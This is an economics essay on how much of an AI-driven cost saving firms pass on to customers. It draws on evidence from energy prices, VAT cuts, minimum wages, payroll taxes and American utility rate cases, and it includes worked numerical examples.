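Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, used US Bureau of Economic Analysis accounts for 61 private industries to compare the quarter that use AI most, according to a Census survey, with the rest. Before 2022, output prices rose by 1.2% a year in the high-AI industries and 2.2% in the others. Over 2022 and 2023, they rose by 2.3% a year in the high-AI industries and 5.6% in the others. The gap in annual price growth therefore widened by 2.3 percentage points, and the paper's statistical model gives the same figure. Labour's share of the value of output also fell by about 1.1 points a year in the high-AI industries relative to the others, while capital's share rose by 0.8.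 If AI caused these changes, both customers and owners gained.

That is a big assumption, and Highfill and Samuels make no claim about causes. The group of heavy AI users contains only 11 industries, observed for two years. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the first of those years was almost over before generative AI was widely used. Prices were also rising unusually fast after the pandemic, and at very different rates across industries.

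*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) measures industries' exposure to AI instead of their use of it. It scores them by how much their workers' jobs involve creative thinking and gathering, processing or analysing information. It compares producer prices in the top and bottom fifths, 165 detailed industries in all, before and after the last quarter of 2022. Annual inflation was 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points higher in the exposed industries, depending on the statistical method. Abo-Zaid attributes this to the cost of adopting AI, including software, retraining and reorganisation. If so, the net saving would be negative at first.

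The explanation is plausible, but the scores measure exposure to AI rather than adoption, so an industry full of analysts scores highly even if none of them uses AI. When Abo-Zaid scored industries by their mix of jobs in 2007 instead of 2019, the estimates rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 points. He takes this as a sign that the main results are conservative. But a 15-year-old job mix should be a worse guide to exposure in 2022, so the scores may reflect some other lasting feature of these industries. Abo-Zaid also cites European research that found lower producer-price inflation where firms had adopted more AI.

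The timing of post-pandemic inflation could explain both results even if AI had no effect. Goods prices surged first and many service prices followed, so prices in industries that handle information would have risen relatively slowly in 2022 and relatively faster afterwards. Abo-Zaid controls for energy costs, suppliers' prices and demand, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Firms may also not have saved enough to move prices at all. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over three years. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that executives at American firms did report productivity gains, but these seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less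 from cost cutting. Savings on this scale seem unlikely to have slowed an industry's price growth by two points a year.

Evidence from individual firms bears a little more directly on the question. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) links a Bank of Italy survey to company accounts. About 11% of the firms were using AI in 2024. Adoption raised productivity and profitability, and adopters expected smaller increases in their own prices than other firms did. This is consistent with firms passing part of their savings on to customers and keeping the rest. However, the prices are managers' forecasts, and the adopters were mostly larger firms, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

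None of these studies records how much unit costs fell, so a pass-through rate can't be calculated from them. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) simulates a market in which the cost cut is known. Two programs sell competing AI services. Each learns by trial and error which prices earn the most, given its rival's last observed price. After 150,000 rounds, the cost of a unit falls from 1.00 to 0.70. Across 60 simulated markets with identical sellers, up-to-date information and frequent repricing, one seller's price fell on average by 56% of the cost cut and the other's by 44%.

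With the same demand and costs, two sellers who each chose the best price against the other's would pass on about 94% of the cost cut. The pricing programs kept much more of it, and customers were worse off in every version of the experiment. This is a reason to watch firms that leave pricing to software, but the numbers mean little outside the simulation. The demand and costs are invented, the experiment has only one size of cost cut, and in 882 of the 960 runs prices were still changing late in the test. The simulated firms also sell AI, while a bus company or an auditor that uses AI to save labour would face different customers and rivals.

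## What energy costs show about pass-through

Studies of energy prices usually record the change in unit cost, which the studies of AI and prices do not. Economists have measured pass-through unusually well for energy because fuel has a published price, engineers know how much fuel a power station burns per unit of electricity, and the price changes often for reasons that no single firm controls. Two of the best-known estimates are about 70% and just over 80%. Both depend on conditions that are mostly absent for AI, so they don't transfer readily to labour savings.

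### Carbon costs in Spanish electricity

In *Pass-through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, Fabra and Reguant (2013) used data from January 2004 to February 2006 to study Spain's wholesale electricity market, where generators sell to retailers and large users. During that period, the European Union began requiring power stations to hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. A plant's emissions cost per megawatt-hour is the permit price multiplied by the tonnes it emits per megawatt-hour.

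Comparing this cost with the electricity price hour by hour gives a pass-through rate of about −0.2, which would mean that higher costs make electricity cheaper. The result is misleading because coal plants, which emit up to three times as much as gas plants, tend to set the price at night, when demand and prices are low.

Fabra and Reguant got round this by using the permit price as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a firm's price only by changing its cost. Spanish generators were too small a part of the European permit market for events in Spanish electricity to move the permit price. After allowing for fuel prices, weather, economic activity and the time of day and year, they found that an extra euro of emissions cost raised the electricity price by 86 cents. Other versions of the calculation gave 77 to 84 cents. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50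 cents to €1.20.

The pass-through rate was close to 100% between 8am and 8pm and roughly 60% at other times. Stopping and restarting a plant is expensive, so a generator may bid below cost at night to keep its plant running.

Most studies of other costs find much lower rates. In one study of beer, only 5% of a change in the exchange rate reached the final price. Fabra and Reguant give three reasons why electricity is different:

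- Every generator that burned fossil fuel faced a similar increase, so none had to worry much about cheaper rivals.
- Demand hardly fell when the price rose. In a simulation of a €1 increase in the permit price, generators' markups changed by less than 1% on average.
- Generators bid in a daily auction for each hour of the next day. The average company changed at least one bid on about 80% of days, so old prices did not linger.

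The companies had received almost all their permits for free but raised their prices anyway, because burning coal used up a permit they could have sold. Prices followed the cost of producing one more unit, regardless of what the companies had spent. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which needed no permits, also received the higher price, and the Spanish government later taxed these windfall profits. Households paid regulated retail prices that did not respond in the short run, so the pass-through rate was 86% in the wholesale market but zero on household bills over that period.

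### From pass-through to shares of the burden

Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, used census records from 1972 to 1997 for American factories making six products. Factories don't report their marginal costs, so the researchers estimated them. They worked out each factory's markup from how strongly its output responded to an input such as materials and from the fraction of revenue it spent on that input, then divided the price by the markup.

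Such estimates contain errors, so energy prices served as the instruments. When the national price of natural gas rises, electricity prices rise most in states that generate power from gas, so factories there face higher costs than similar factories elsewhere. A second set of instruments was based on differences in the fuels that industries burn.

On average, a $1 increase in marginal cost raised the price by about 70 cents. The estimates were 71 to 83 cents using instruments based on states' electricity and 59 cents using those based on industries' fuels. The price increase also differed greatly between products.

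| Product | Price rise per $1 of extra marginal cost | Customers' share of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | $1.81 | 46% |
| Boxes | $1.44 | 63% |
| Plywood | $1.07 | 64% |
| Concrete | $0.78 | 58% |
| Bread | $0.68 | 43% |
| Petrol refining | $0.32 | 31% |

The last column comes from a formula that generalises Weyl and Fabinger's to the cost of a single input. It can be written as

customers' share = ρ / (1 + θρ)

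Here ρ is the pass-through rate, and θ runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly. Ganapati and colleagues calculate θ by multiplying the markup, as a fraction of the price, by the elasticity of demand. For bread, the markup is 0.17 and the elasticity is 5.23, so θ is 0.89. The customers' share is ρ / (1 + θρ). With ρ at 0.68, that is 0.68 / (1 + 0.89 × 0.68), or about 42%, which differs from the table only because of rounding.

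Cement makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose, yet customers bore less than half of the burden. The makers lost sales on which they had earned a large margin, and the formula counts that lost profit as part of the burden. The formula divides the gain from a small cost saving in the same proportions.

The individual figures are less reliable than the average. Cement's markup and elasticity imply a θ of 1.65, above the monopoly value of 1, so at least one of the cement estimates must be far off. The instruments for bread and petrol were weak. The method also covers only variable costs, so it leaves out much of the office work that AI can do.

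### A saving that only some refiners made

The low figure for petrol is odd, because drivers don't buy much less of it when the price rises. In *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, Muehlegger and Sweeney (2017) offer an explanation based on a fall in costs that affected only some American refiners.

Between 2010 and 2015, the shale oil boom pushed the main American oil price to an average of $12 a barrel below the world benchmark. A 1970s ban still blocked most crude exports, and there were too few pipelines to carry the new supply to the coasts. Refineries in the Midwest and the Rocky Mountains could buy this oil cheaply, as could refineries elsewhere that were equipped for light oil. Competing refineries, some of them nearby, sold identical fuel but saved little.

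When one refiner's costs changed by $1, its own price changed by about 5 cents. Its price changed by about 22 cents when the costs of all American refiners changed by $1, and by close to the full dollar when foreign refiners' costs changed as well. The last estimate is the least certain because it uses the world oil price as a proxy for foreign refiners' costs. Muehlegger and Sweeney argue that the earlier petrol estimate measured cost changes shared only within a region, for which they find a similar rate of 26%.

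RBB Economics found no clear evidence on how much it matters whether rivals share a saving, but in oil refining it matters enormously. The refining case is also closer to AI than a carbon price is, because only firms with suitable equipment could use the cost cut. But the 5 cents can't be applied directly to AI. A refiner sells the same product as many rivals and gains little by undercutting them, whereas one of three or four local service firms has more influence on the price.

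### Gas bills under regulation

Spanish generators, deregulated power plants in the United States, and the factories and refineries all sold at market prices. *Shock Value* (Hausman 2019) studies American household gas bills, where regulators usually approve the charges. These bills include a fixed fee and a charge per unit of gas. When the cost of gas changed, the unit charge changed by all or nearly all of that amount, while the fixed fee moved in the opposite direction. Hausman links this to utilities' and regulators' stated wish to protect customers from "bill shock".

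In an invented example, a household uses 50 units of gas a month and the cost of gas rises by 10 cents a unit. The utility raises its unit charge by 10 cents, which adds $5 to the bill, but lowers its fixed fee by $1. Pass-through is 100% for the unit charge and 80% for the whole bill. Looking only at the unit charge overstates the household's loss here, and it would overstate the household's gain from a labour saving if a utility advertised a lower unit charge while raising its fixed fee. An analyst should therefore always use the whole bill.

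The high pass-through rate for the unit charge is weak evidence of how a utility would treat a saving it could keep, because the rate is largely set in advance by an adjustment clause. American gas utilities typically recover the cost of gas through this clause, a standing rule that changes bills when the wholesale price changes, without a full review of the company's costs.

### What the newest estimates add

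Research published in 2026 mostly repeats the older figures. *A Market Design Proposal for Decoupling Carbon and Electricity Prices* (2026) relies on the Spanish study and on similarly high rates found in Germany. *Modelling and Calibration of Climate-Related Credit Risk Under the Emissions Trading System* (2026) cites 0.8 as the usual value and also estimates the rate from European prices between 2019 and 2021. It excludes 2022 onwards because carbon and gas prices then rose together, so a regression would attribute part of the effect of gas to the carbon price and produce a rate above 1.

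The most useful new evidence comes from Georgia, where gas suppliers compete for households. *Energy price pass-through with long-term contracts* (2026) found that 12-month fixed-price contracts passed on almost all of the change in wholesale costs, so high pass-through evidently doesn't require daily auctions. But contract prices followed wholesale costs at and before signing far more than costs during the contract, so a customer who signed just before costs fell would have had to wait for the benefit.

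*Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (2026), a review of carbon tax studies, describes full pass-through as a reasonable short-term assumption, but notes that the evidence is still emerging. Part of its support is the Spanish result, which it presents as full pass-through to consumers. This overstates the result, because the 86% pass-through was to wholesale prices, at a time when household prices were not responding.

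### How labour savings differ

One of the conditions behind these high rates does carry over to many regulated services. Households can't easily do without water or electricity, and building owners can't skip a safety inspection that the law requires, so demand is inelastic there too. The other conditions mostly fail:

- A carbon price affects every fossil-fuel generator on the same day. A saving from AI begins with the firm that installs it, and its rivals may take years to follow. Until they do, it can keep most of the saving without losing customers.
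- Energy prices can jump overnight, and anyone can look them up. A labour saving builds up gradually as staff leave and the software improves, and outsiders see only estimates of it. Even in Spain, generators' bids rose by about 96 cents for each euro of emissions cost but only 60 cents for each euro of estimated fuel cost. One likely reason is that many bought fuel on long-term contracts, so the market price was a poor measure of what they paid. An AI supplier's estimate of hours saved may be no better.
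- Fuel is almost entirely a marginal cost. AI may instead save fixed costs, such as the pay of planners or finance staff, which have little immediate effect on prices.
- Adjustment clauses cover fuel because a utility can't control what fuel costs. Cutting labour takes effort, and a utility that had to hand over the whole saving at once would have little reason to make it. Regulators therefore have a good reason not to write such a clause for labour.
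- Most energy estimates combine cost increases with cost cuts, while a labour saving is always a cut. The two may not have equal effects: petrol prices, for example, tend to rise fast and fall slowly.

### Adjusting an energy estimate

In this invented example, a city licenses four firms of equal size to inspect lifts. The firms set their own fees in two-year contracts, which have no adjustment clause and whose expiry dates are spread evenly over time. AI takes over report-writing and some office work. Of the net saving, 60% comes from inspectors' time and 40% from office costs. The firms adopt the software at different times, so an average of two are using it over five years.

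| Step | Multiply by | Fee cut per £1 saved, starting from 70% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy estimate | – | 70p | 80p |
| Only savings in inspectors' time affect fees | 0.6 | 42p | 48p |
| On average, half the firms have the saving | 0.5 | 21p | 24p |
| Customers wait an average of one year in five for a new fee | 0.8 | 17p | 19p |

In a real case, the 60% would come from the firms' payrolls and the one-year wait from their contracts, but the rest is judgement. Starting from an energy figure assumes that inspectors would price like manufacturers or generators if they faced the same kind of cost change. The second step assumes that savings in office costs don't lower fees at all, although many firms say they set prices to cover their full costs. The third step requires a forecast of adoption and assumes, as the Cournot model does, that the price falls in proportion to the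 number of firms that save. Some of the third step's discount may already be in the 70%, because the factories' energy costs differed from state to state.

The answer varies widely with the assumptions. If all four firms adopt the software at the start and treat office savings like any other savings, the fee falls by 56p to 64p for each £1 saved. If one firm remains the only user for five years, the fee falls by 8p to 10p. Finding out how many of the firms have the software and how they set their fees would narrow that range more than better energy estimates, which would make little difference.

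The 17p to 19p understates customers' share of the total saving. In the Cournot model, firms without the software have to match the lower fee, so their customers benefit too. When half the firms save, customers as a group gain about 34p to 38p for each £1 saved across the market. The extra comes out of the profits of the firms that have not yet adopted AI.

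## What tax cuts and wage rises show about pass-through

Restaurant and hairdresser prices after cuts in value-added tax (VAT) are a better guide than energy prices to how a cost cut affects prices in a trade that spends heavily on staff. European prices include VAT, which a firm collects from customers and sends to the government after subtracting the VAT it has paid to its suppliers. If the rate falls and the menu price stays the same, a restaurant keeps more of every bill, much as it would if each meal took less paid time to cook and serve.

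A VAT cut on restaurant meals should reach customers more easily than a saving from AI. Every restaurant gets the cut on the same day, newspapers report it, and it applies to each extra meal sold, so it works like a fall in marginal cost.

### French restaurants

On 1 July 2009, France cut VAT on sit-down meals from 19.6% to 5.5%, the rate takeaways already paid. In *Who Really Benefits from Consumption Tax Cuts?*, Benzarti and Carloni compared sit-down restaurants with other market services whose VAT did not change, such as shops, hotels and estate agents.

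Meal prices fell by 1.3% in the first month. The paper divides this by the 14.1-point tax cut and reports a pass-through rate of 9.7%. But a restaurant that passed on the whole tax cut would have lowered a €119.60 bill to €105.50, a fall of 11.8%. The 1.3% fall is 11% of that. After 30 months, meals were 1.9% cheaper relative to prices in the comparison group, or about 16% of the full 11.8%.

To find who received the rest, Benzarti and Carloni multiplied the change in each group's price or return by the group's share of restaurant sales before the reform. For example, staff costs were 39% of sales, and the cost per employee was 6.7% higher after 30 months, so employees gained 2.6% of sales. The same calculation gives 7.8% for owners, 1.7% for suppliers of food and other materials, and 1.9% for customers. Owners therefore received 7.8 of the total 14.0, or 55.7%.

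| Share of the VAT cut | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 57.7% | 62.4% | 55.7% |
| Employees | 4.1% | 12.8% | 18.6% |
| Suppliers | 14.4% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| Customers | 23.7% | 16.1% | 13.6% |

Suppliers benefited quickly. Within six months, restaurants' spending on materials had risen by 4.4%, although they sold no more meals, while their cost per employee had risen by only 1.1%. A year later, the cost per employee was up by 4.9%, a larger increase than for materials. When the saving comes from AI, the supplier best placed to benefit early is the AI vendor.

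The estimate of the employees' share is probably too high. France ended a payroll subsidy for restaurants and hotels on the same date, so part of the rise in the cost per employee replaced the lost subsidy rather than raising pay. Allowing for this lowers the average rise over the whole period from 3.9% to 2.1%. Spending on materials may also have grown for other reasons, such as higher food prices. Benzarti and Carloni therefore treat their estimate of the owners' share as a minimum.

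In an April 2009 agreement with the government, many restaurateurs had promised a different split, with equal shares of the gain for customers, workers and themselves, according to Benzarti and Carloni's 2018 policy brief, *Who benefited from the July 2009 sit-down restaurant value-added tax cuts?* The agreement was not binding and covered only about half the industry.

### Haircuts in Finland and the Netherlands

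Finland cut VAT on hairdressing from 22% to 8% in January 2007, under a European experiment with lower taxes on labour-intensive services. Hairdressers were eligible for the experiment but beauty salons were not, which makes the salons a good comparison group. Kosonen (2015), in *More and cheaper haircuts after VAT cut?*, found that hairdressers passed on about half of the tax cut to customers through lower prices. They sold hardly any more haircuts, and their profits rose significantly.

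Few customers saw a price cut of about half the tax saving. *What Goes Up May Not Come Down* (Benzarti, Carloni and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in a survey of hairdressers' price lists, 61% of prices had not changed a month after the tax cut, and only 12% had fallen by close to the full saving. With so many prices unchanged, the average price cut in this survey was almost certainly less than half the saving.

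The Netherlands had a very different result when it cut VAT on hairdressing from 17.5% to 6% in January 2000. *Cheaper and More Haircuts After VAT Cut?* (Jongen, Lejour and Massenz, 2018) also used beauty salons as the main comparison, and found close to full pass-through, with no clear effect on sales or employment. The trade, the method and the size of the cut were all similar, so an analyst who had only one of these studies would have badly misjudged pass-through in the other country.

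The Finnish figure is closer to the usual finding. *Restaurant VAT cut*, by Kosonen and Harju, reports that when Finland cut VAT on restaurant meals from 22% to 13% in 2010, prices fell by only 2%, roughly a quarter of full pass-through. *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, Benzarti's 2024 research review, concludes that VAT cuts mostly benefit firms, while customers bear most of the cost of VAT increases.

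### Do prices fall as readily as they rise?

Finland ended its experiment in January 2012 by raising VAT on hairdressing from 9% to 23%. (A general increase had already added a point to the lower rate.) Benzarti and colleagues found that prices responded about twice as strongly to the rise as they had to the cut. This time 48% of prices rose by roughly the full amount of the tax increase, and only 27% stayed the same.

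After the tax increase, hairdressers and beauty salons paid the same tax, as they had before 2007, when their prices were similar. But three and a half years later, haircuts were still more expensive relative to beauty salon services. Customers therefore probably paid more than they would have if the government had never cut the tax. Hairdressers' profits rose by about 22% after the cut and fell by only about 10% after the increase.

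The same researchers also examined every VAT change in 27 European Union countries from 1996 to 2015. In the month of the change, prices rose by 34% of the amount expected under full pass-through after a VAT increase, and fell by 7% of that amount after a cut. They did not move significantly further over the next ten months. *VAT cuts do not increase consumer purchasing power*, a summary by the Finnish economic research institute VATT, describes the response to increases as three to four times as large, although the ratio of the two percentages is closer to five.

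Governments might raise and cut VAT in different economic conditions, which could make prices seem to respond more to increases than to cuts even if they don't. Benzarti and colleagues found no link between the timing of VAT changes and output or unemployment in the preceding year. The difference also remained when they compared only increases and cuts of similar size, on similar goods and in similar conditions. Hungary provides a cleaner test because it cut its standard rate from 25% to 20% in 2006 and restored it in 2009. Prices there also stayed higher for several years than they would have if they had responded equally to both changes.

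Economists have long known a milder version of this pattern as "rockets and feathers". Petrol prices rise quickly when crude oil becomes more expensive and fall slowly when it becomes cheaper. Benzarti and colleagues cite two studies of this difference. It lasted one month in a 1997 study by Borenstein, Cameron and Gilbert, and three to five months in Peltzman's 2000 study of a wider range of goods. After that, prices had fallen by as much as an equal cost increase would have raised them.

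How much customers gain from a cost cut depends on whether firms pass it on late or permanently keep part of it. Over five years, a four-month delay reduces customers' gain by about 7%. If firms permanently pass on only half as much of a cut as they would of a rise, customers lose 50% of the gain. Studies have found this lasting gap in services such as hairdressing and restaurants, which are closer than petrol to most of the work that AI might replace.

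### Why might the gap last?

Ordinary supply and demand can't easily explain why large tax cuts and large tax rises affect prices differently. This can happen if demand is much more elastic at some prices than at others, but the difference would have to be enormous. Benzarti and colleagues calculate that, under perfect competition, the elasticity would need to exceed 15 to explain the results for Finnish haircuts and 100 to explain the EU-wide results. Earlier research put the elasticity of demand for Finnish haircuts at 0.2.

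They also consider two kinds of friction that could keep prices from falling. If changing a price is costly, a firm may leave it alone after a tax cut and let inflation erode it. But within a few years, the gap between the actual price and the most profitable one should be large enough to justify a new price list. A salon that is already full has no reason to cut prices to attract more customers. But prices should then drift down as salons expand, and in Finland they didn't.

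Weak competition fits the evidence better. Finnish hairdressers need no licence and little money to open a salon, yet the higher profits attracted hardly any new ones. Markups responded similarly in districts with many hairdressers and districts with few. Salons with low profit margins behaved most asymmetrically, which suggests that some owners used the tax cut to repair their finances.

Customers' ideas of fairness may also matter, because people tend to accept a price rise when they know that costs have gone up, but may not know what the price ought to be after costs fall. Managers may also have expected the old tax rate to return, as was planned from the start in Finland. A saving from AI is more likely to last, so the results for Finnish hairdressers may understate how much of it firms would pass on. But French restaurants passed on even less of their tax cut, which had no planned end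 date.

Benzarti and colleagues could not use their data to test the explanations based on fairness and expectations. The cause of the gap matters for regulated services. If the gap exists because customers can't see costs, a transport authority that can see an operator's payroll should be able to avoid it. If it exists because rivals are slow to undercut each other, seeing the payroll will help only when the authority can renegotiate the price or invite new bids.

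### Cuts that everyone knows about

One objection is that firms pass on more of a cost cut when it affects all of them and is publicised well enough for shoppers to notice. Portugal's temporary VAT cut on selected foods is a recent example. Bernardino, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *The Full, Persistent, and Symmetric Pass-Through of a Temporary VAT Cut*, tracked daily online prices and found that shops passed on the whole cut and kept prices down for as long as it lasted. When the tax returned, prices went back to their earlier trend.

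The researchers suggest this happened because high inflation had made shoppers unusually alert to food prices, and because producers' prices were falling when the cut took effect. Stockholm University's *Cutting VAT, Cutting Prices* adds clear communication and cooperative retail markets as conditions for the result. Similar attention may explain why petrol prices in Indiana fell when the governor suspended a 5% petrol tax for 120 days in 2000, an election year, and rose by a similar amount when the tax returned.

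Publicity isn't enough to make firms pass on a tax cut. The French restaurant cut was also industry-wide and followed years of public argument and a signed agreement, yet restaurants passed on very little of it. High inflation isn't enough either. When Argentina temporarily removed a 21% VAT while prices were rising by about 50% a year, shops passed on only about half of the cut, according to Benzarti's review.

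Part of the difference may come from the number of competitors. Across 16 European countries between 1999 and 2019, industries with low concentration passed on 50% of a VAT change immediately, while those dominated by a few firms passed on almost nothing (Bernardino, Brinca and colleagues, *Why VAT Pass-Through Varies Across Countries*, 2025). João Quelhas, who worked on the Portuguese study, warned that pass-through from Sweden's planned cut to VAT on food might be smaller because three large retailers dominate the market (Stockholm University, *João Quelhas about food VAT on SVT*, 2025). But concentration accounts for only 16% of the variation in pass-through between countries, and it probably doesn't explain the French result, since France has tens of thousands of restaurants.

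If publicity does raise pass-through, the objection strengthens the case for a low estimate with AI. When a lift-inspection firm automates its reports, the government doesn't announce it as it would a tax cut, and customers have no published figure, like a tax rate, to show them how much the firm's costs have fallen.

### When the cost is labour itself

Hungary raised its monthly minimum wage from 25,500 forints to 40,000 in January 2001 and to 50,000 a year later. The increases took it from about 35% of the median wage to 55%. *Who Pays for the Minimum Wage?* (Harasztosi and Lindner, 2019) used tax records to compare firms by the share of their workers who had earned less than the new minimum.

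By 2002, labour costs in a firm where every worker had earned less than the new minimum wage had risen by 3.8% of its original revenue, relative to a firm with no such workers. On the same comparison, its revenue after paying for materials and minor items had risen by 2.8% of original revenue. Harasztosi and Lindner count that increase as the part customers paid, which is 74% of the rise in labour costs. Owners paid the other 26%, mainly through lower profits. After four years, the customers' share was 77% and the owners' share was 23%.

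Customers paid a larger share of the wage rise where foreign competition was weak. A Hungarian exporter that raised its prices lost sales to foreign firms whose wages had not changed, whereas a local service competed with firms facing the same increase. Bus companies and lift inspectors are like the local service, so their customers may pay more than 75% of a wage rise that affects the whole trade.

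This 75% should not be treated as a pass-through rate for AI. It is a share of the extra labour cost, calculated from revenue. It is close to a pass-through rate only if sales hardly change, as seems to have happened in Hungary's local services. More importantly, the minimum wage raised costs for every employer in the country, and every customer could read about it.

A Swedish payroll tax cut resembles an AI saving because it made labour cheaper. Swedish employers normally pay payroll tax of about 31% on top of wages. In July 2007 the government cut the rate to 21.3% for workers aged 19 to 25, and in January 2009 it lowered the rate to 15.5% and included 26-year-olds. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, found that eligible workers' pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older workers. Employers' costs for young staff therefore fell,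 and youth employment rose by two to three percentage points.

The researchers also compared firms that had employed many young people before the reform with firms that had employed a moderate number. The first group received an extra saving worth 2.4% of its labour costs. Its sales, profits and workforce grew faster, and its average pay rose by an extra 1.9%, with older staff benefiting too. On this comparison, most of the extra saving per worker went into higher pay, leaving little for lower prices.

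Saez and colleagues did not measure what customers paid. According to Benzarti's review, nobody has yet established how much of a payroll tax reaches consumers, because that requires price data linked to individual firms. The closest precedent for a cut in labour costs therefore provides no pass-through rate.

In *Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Payroll Taxes?* (2026), Bozio, Breda and colleagues studied six large French reforms of payroll and income taxes. Workers bore the full cost of contributions that clearly raised their own benefits, such as pensions, but little of the cost of employer taxes that did not. The rise in employers' National Insurance that British bus operators faced in April 2025 brought drivers no extra benefits, so passengers, councils and owners probably bore most of it. The French study can't show how the cost was split among them.

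### Choosing a rate for an AI saving

The analyst should start with evidence on cost cuts, then look for the service most like the one being studied. Using the pass-through rates from this evidence as a starting point assumes that every firm has the saving and that it reduces marginal cost.

| Service | Nearest evidence | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many small firms that set their own prices | VAT cuts for French restaurants and Finnish hairdressers | 0.1 to 0.5 |
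| A few licensed firms that set their own prices | VAT changes in concentrated European industries | Close to 0, with 0.5 as a high case |
| An everyday purchase, with a well-publicised saving | Portugal's VAT cut on food | Up to 1 |
| A price set by a regulator or a contract | None of these studies | Depends on the pricing rule |

The ranges are judgements, and Dutch haircut prices show that a pass-through rate near 1 is possible even in the first row. The 2017 cut in American corporate tax is a better precedent for the last row, because it lowered the costs of utilities whose prices regulators control.

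Suppose the four lift-inspection firms in the previous section have all adopted the software and together save £1 million a year on inspectors' time. At Hungary's minimum-wage figure of 75%, customers would get £750,000. If firms pass on cuts only half as fully as rises, as Finnish hairdressers did, customers would get £375,000. Scaling the 75% by the European ratio of 7 to 34 instead would give them about £154,000. Using the minimum-wage figure unadjusted would therefore overstate customers' gain by a factor of two to five.

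Slow adoption, fixed costs and two-year contracts reduce the figure further. With the same adjustments as in the energy example, the fee falls by 12p for each £1 saved if the starting pass-through rate is 50%, and by about 2p if it is 10%. With only four licensed firms and no publicity, the lower figure is easier to defend unless large customers, such as councils and property companies, can make the firms compete for their contracts.

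## American utilities whose prices follow their costs

Under cost-of-service regulation, an American electricity, gas or water company keeps what it saves on labour until its next rate case, the proceeding in which a state commission resets its prices. Customers therefore receive none of the saving for a few years and nearly all of it afterwards, so each side's share depends mainly on how long customers wait.

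### Inside a rate case

The commission works out how much the company may collect from its customers in a year:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the company's wires, pipes, buildings and other capital, after depreciation. The allowed return on it pays interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. Wages are an operating cost, and the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission lists them alongside fuel, materials and benefits. The average price is the revenue requirement divided by expected sales.

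A hypothetical electricity company has operating costs of $600 million, depreciation of $200 million, taxes of $100 million and a rate base of $4 billion. An allowed return of 7% on the rate base adds $280 million, so the revenue requirement is $1,180 million. If the company sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 11.8 cents.

AI then cuts the company's costs by a net $10 million a year. The company still charges 11.8 cents until its next rate case, so it makes an extra $10 million a year before tax. At that rate case, the commission sets the price using operating costs of $590 million, and the price falls to 11.7 cents.

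Commissions usually base prices on a single 12-month "test year" (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025, *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*). A saving that begins just after the test year can therefore have no effect on the new prices. Redundancy pay that falls inside the test year could raise prices for as long as the new prices apply, unless the commission excludes one-off costs.

### The firm's share of a lasting saving

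Suppose the company saves an amount S every year for ever, starting just after a rate case, and keeps it for L years. At a discount rate of r, all the savings together are worth S/r today. When customers take over after L years, the remaining savings are worth S/r at that date, which is (S/r) × (1 + r)^−L today. The firm has the rest, so

firm's share = 1 − (1 + r)^−L

With a three-year wait and a discount rate of 7%, the firm's share is 18%. With a five-year wait and a rate of 5%, it is 22%. In the first case, a permanent saving of $10 million a year is worth $143 million today, of which the firm gets $26 million and customers get $117 million.

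In the American electricity and gas rate cases that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis studied, prices lasted 3.3 years on average before the next case replaced them, though this varied enormously.

A permanent saving is less realistic than a temporary one. If the company would have found the same saving by other means after ten years, analysts should count only those ten years of savings as AI's contribution. The company still keeps the savings from the first three years, which at a 7% discount rate are worth 37% of the ten-year total. An analyst who wrongly assumes that a saving is permanent will therefore understate the company's share.

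### What lengthens or shortens the wait

A company that keeps finding savings always has some that its prices don't yet reflect. With rate cases every three years, a company that finds a single saving of $10 million a year keeps $30 million of the $90 million saved over nine years, or 33%. If it finds another $10 million in annual savings every year, it keeps $10 million, $20 million and $30 million in the three years before each reset, for a nine-year total of $180 million out of $450 million, or 40%.

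Steady savings can also delay the next rate case. Wages and material costs usually rise until a utility has to ask for higher prices. If AI savings offset those increases, the utility can leave its prices unchanged, and customers see no increase to complain about. At a 7% discount rate, doubling the wait from three years to six raises the utility's share of a permanent saving from 18% to 33%. Consumer advocates can also request a rate case, but they would first have to notice that costs had fallen.

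Utilities do seem to time their requests for new prices, known as rate cases, to their advantage. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that for each extra year a set of prices lasted, the gap between shareholders' allowed return and government bond yields was 0.14 percentage points wider. Allowed returns also rose faster after an increase in bond yields than they fell after a decrease. This evidence concerns the cost of capital, but a utility has the same reason to wait when its wage bill falls. When its costs are rising, waiting works against it, so a delay is not always a sign of hidden savings. Exelon, a large American utility group, withdrew new rate cases at its subsidiary PECO for reasons of timing and affordability, and MarketBeat (2026) counted this as a risk for investors.

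A true-up is one of two kinds of rule that reduce the firm's share of savings. It compares actual costs with the amount built into prices, then refunds the difference to customers or charges them for it. Utilities commonly have one for fuel. A yearly true-up for wages would cut the wait before customers receive the savings to about a year. At a 7% discount rate, the firm's share would fall to under 7%, removing most of its reason to automate.

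An earnings-sharing rule makes the company refund part of any profit above a threshold. Suppose shareholders supply $2 billion, half the example company's capital, and the company may keep the first half percentage point of return above the allowed level and half of anything beyond it. The $10 million saving is worth $7.9 million after 21% tax, which adds 0.4 points to the return, so the company keeps it all until the next rate case. A $40 million saving adds 1.6 points, and the company keeps about two-thirds of it. If the next case is three years away, the rule lowers the company's share of that permanent saving from 18% to 12%. British price caps include this kind of sharing.

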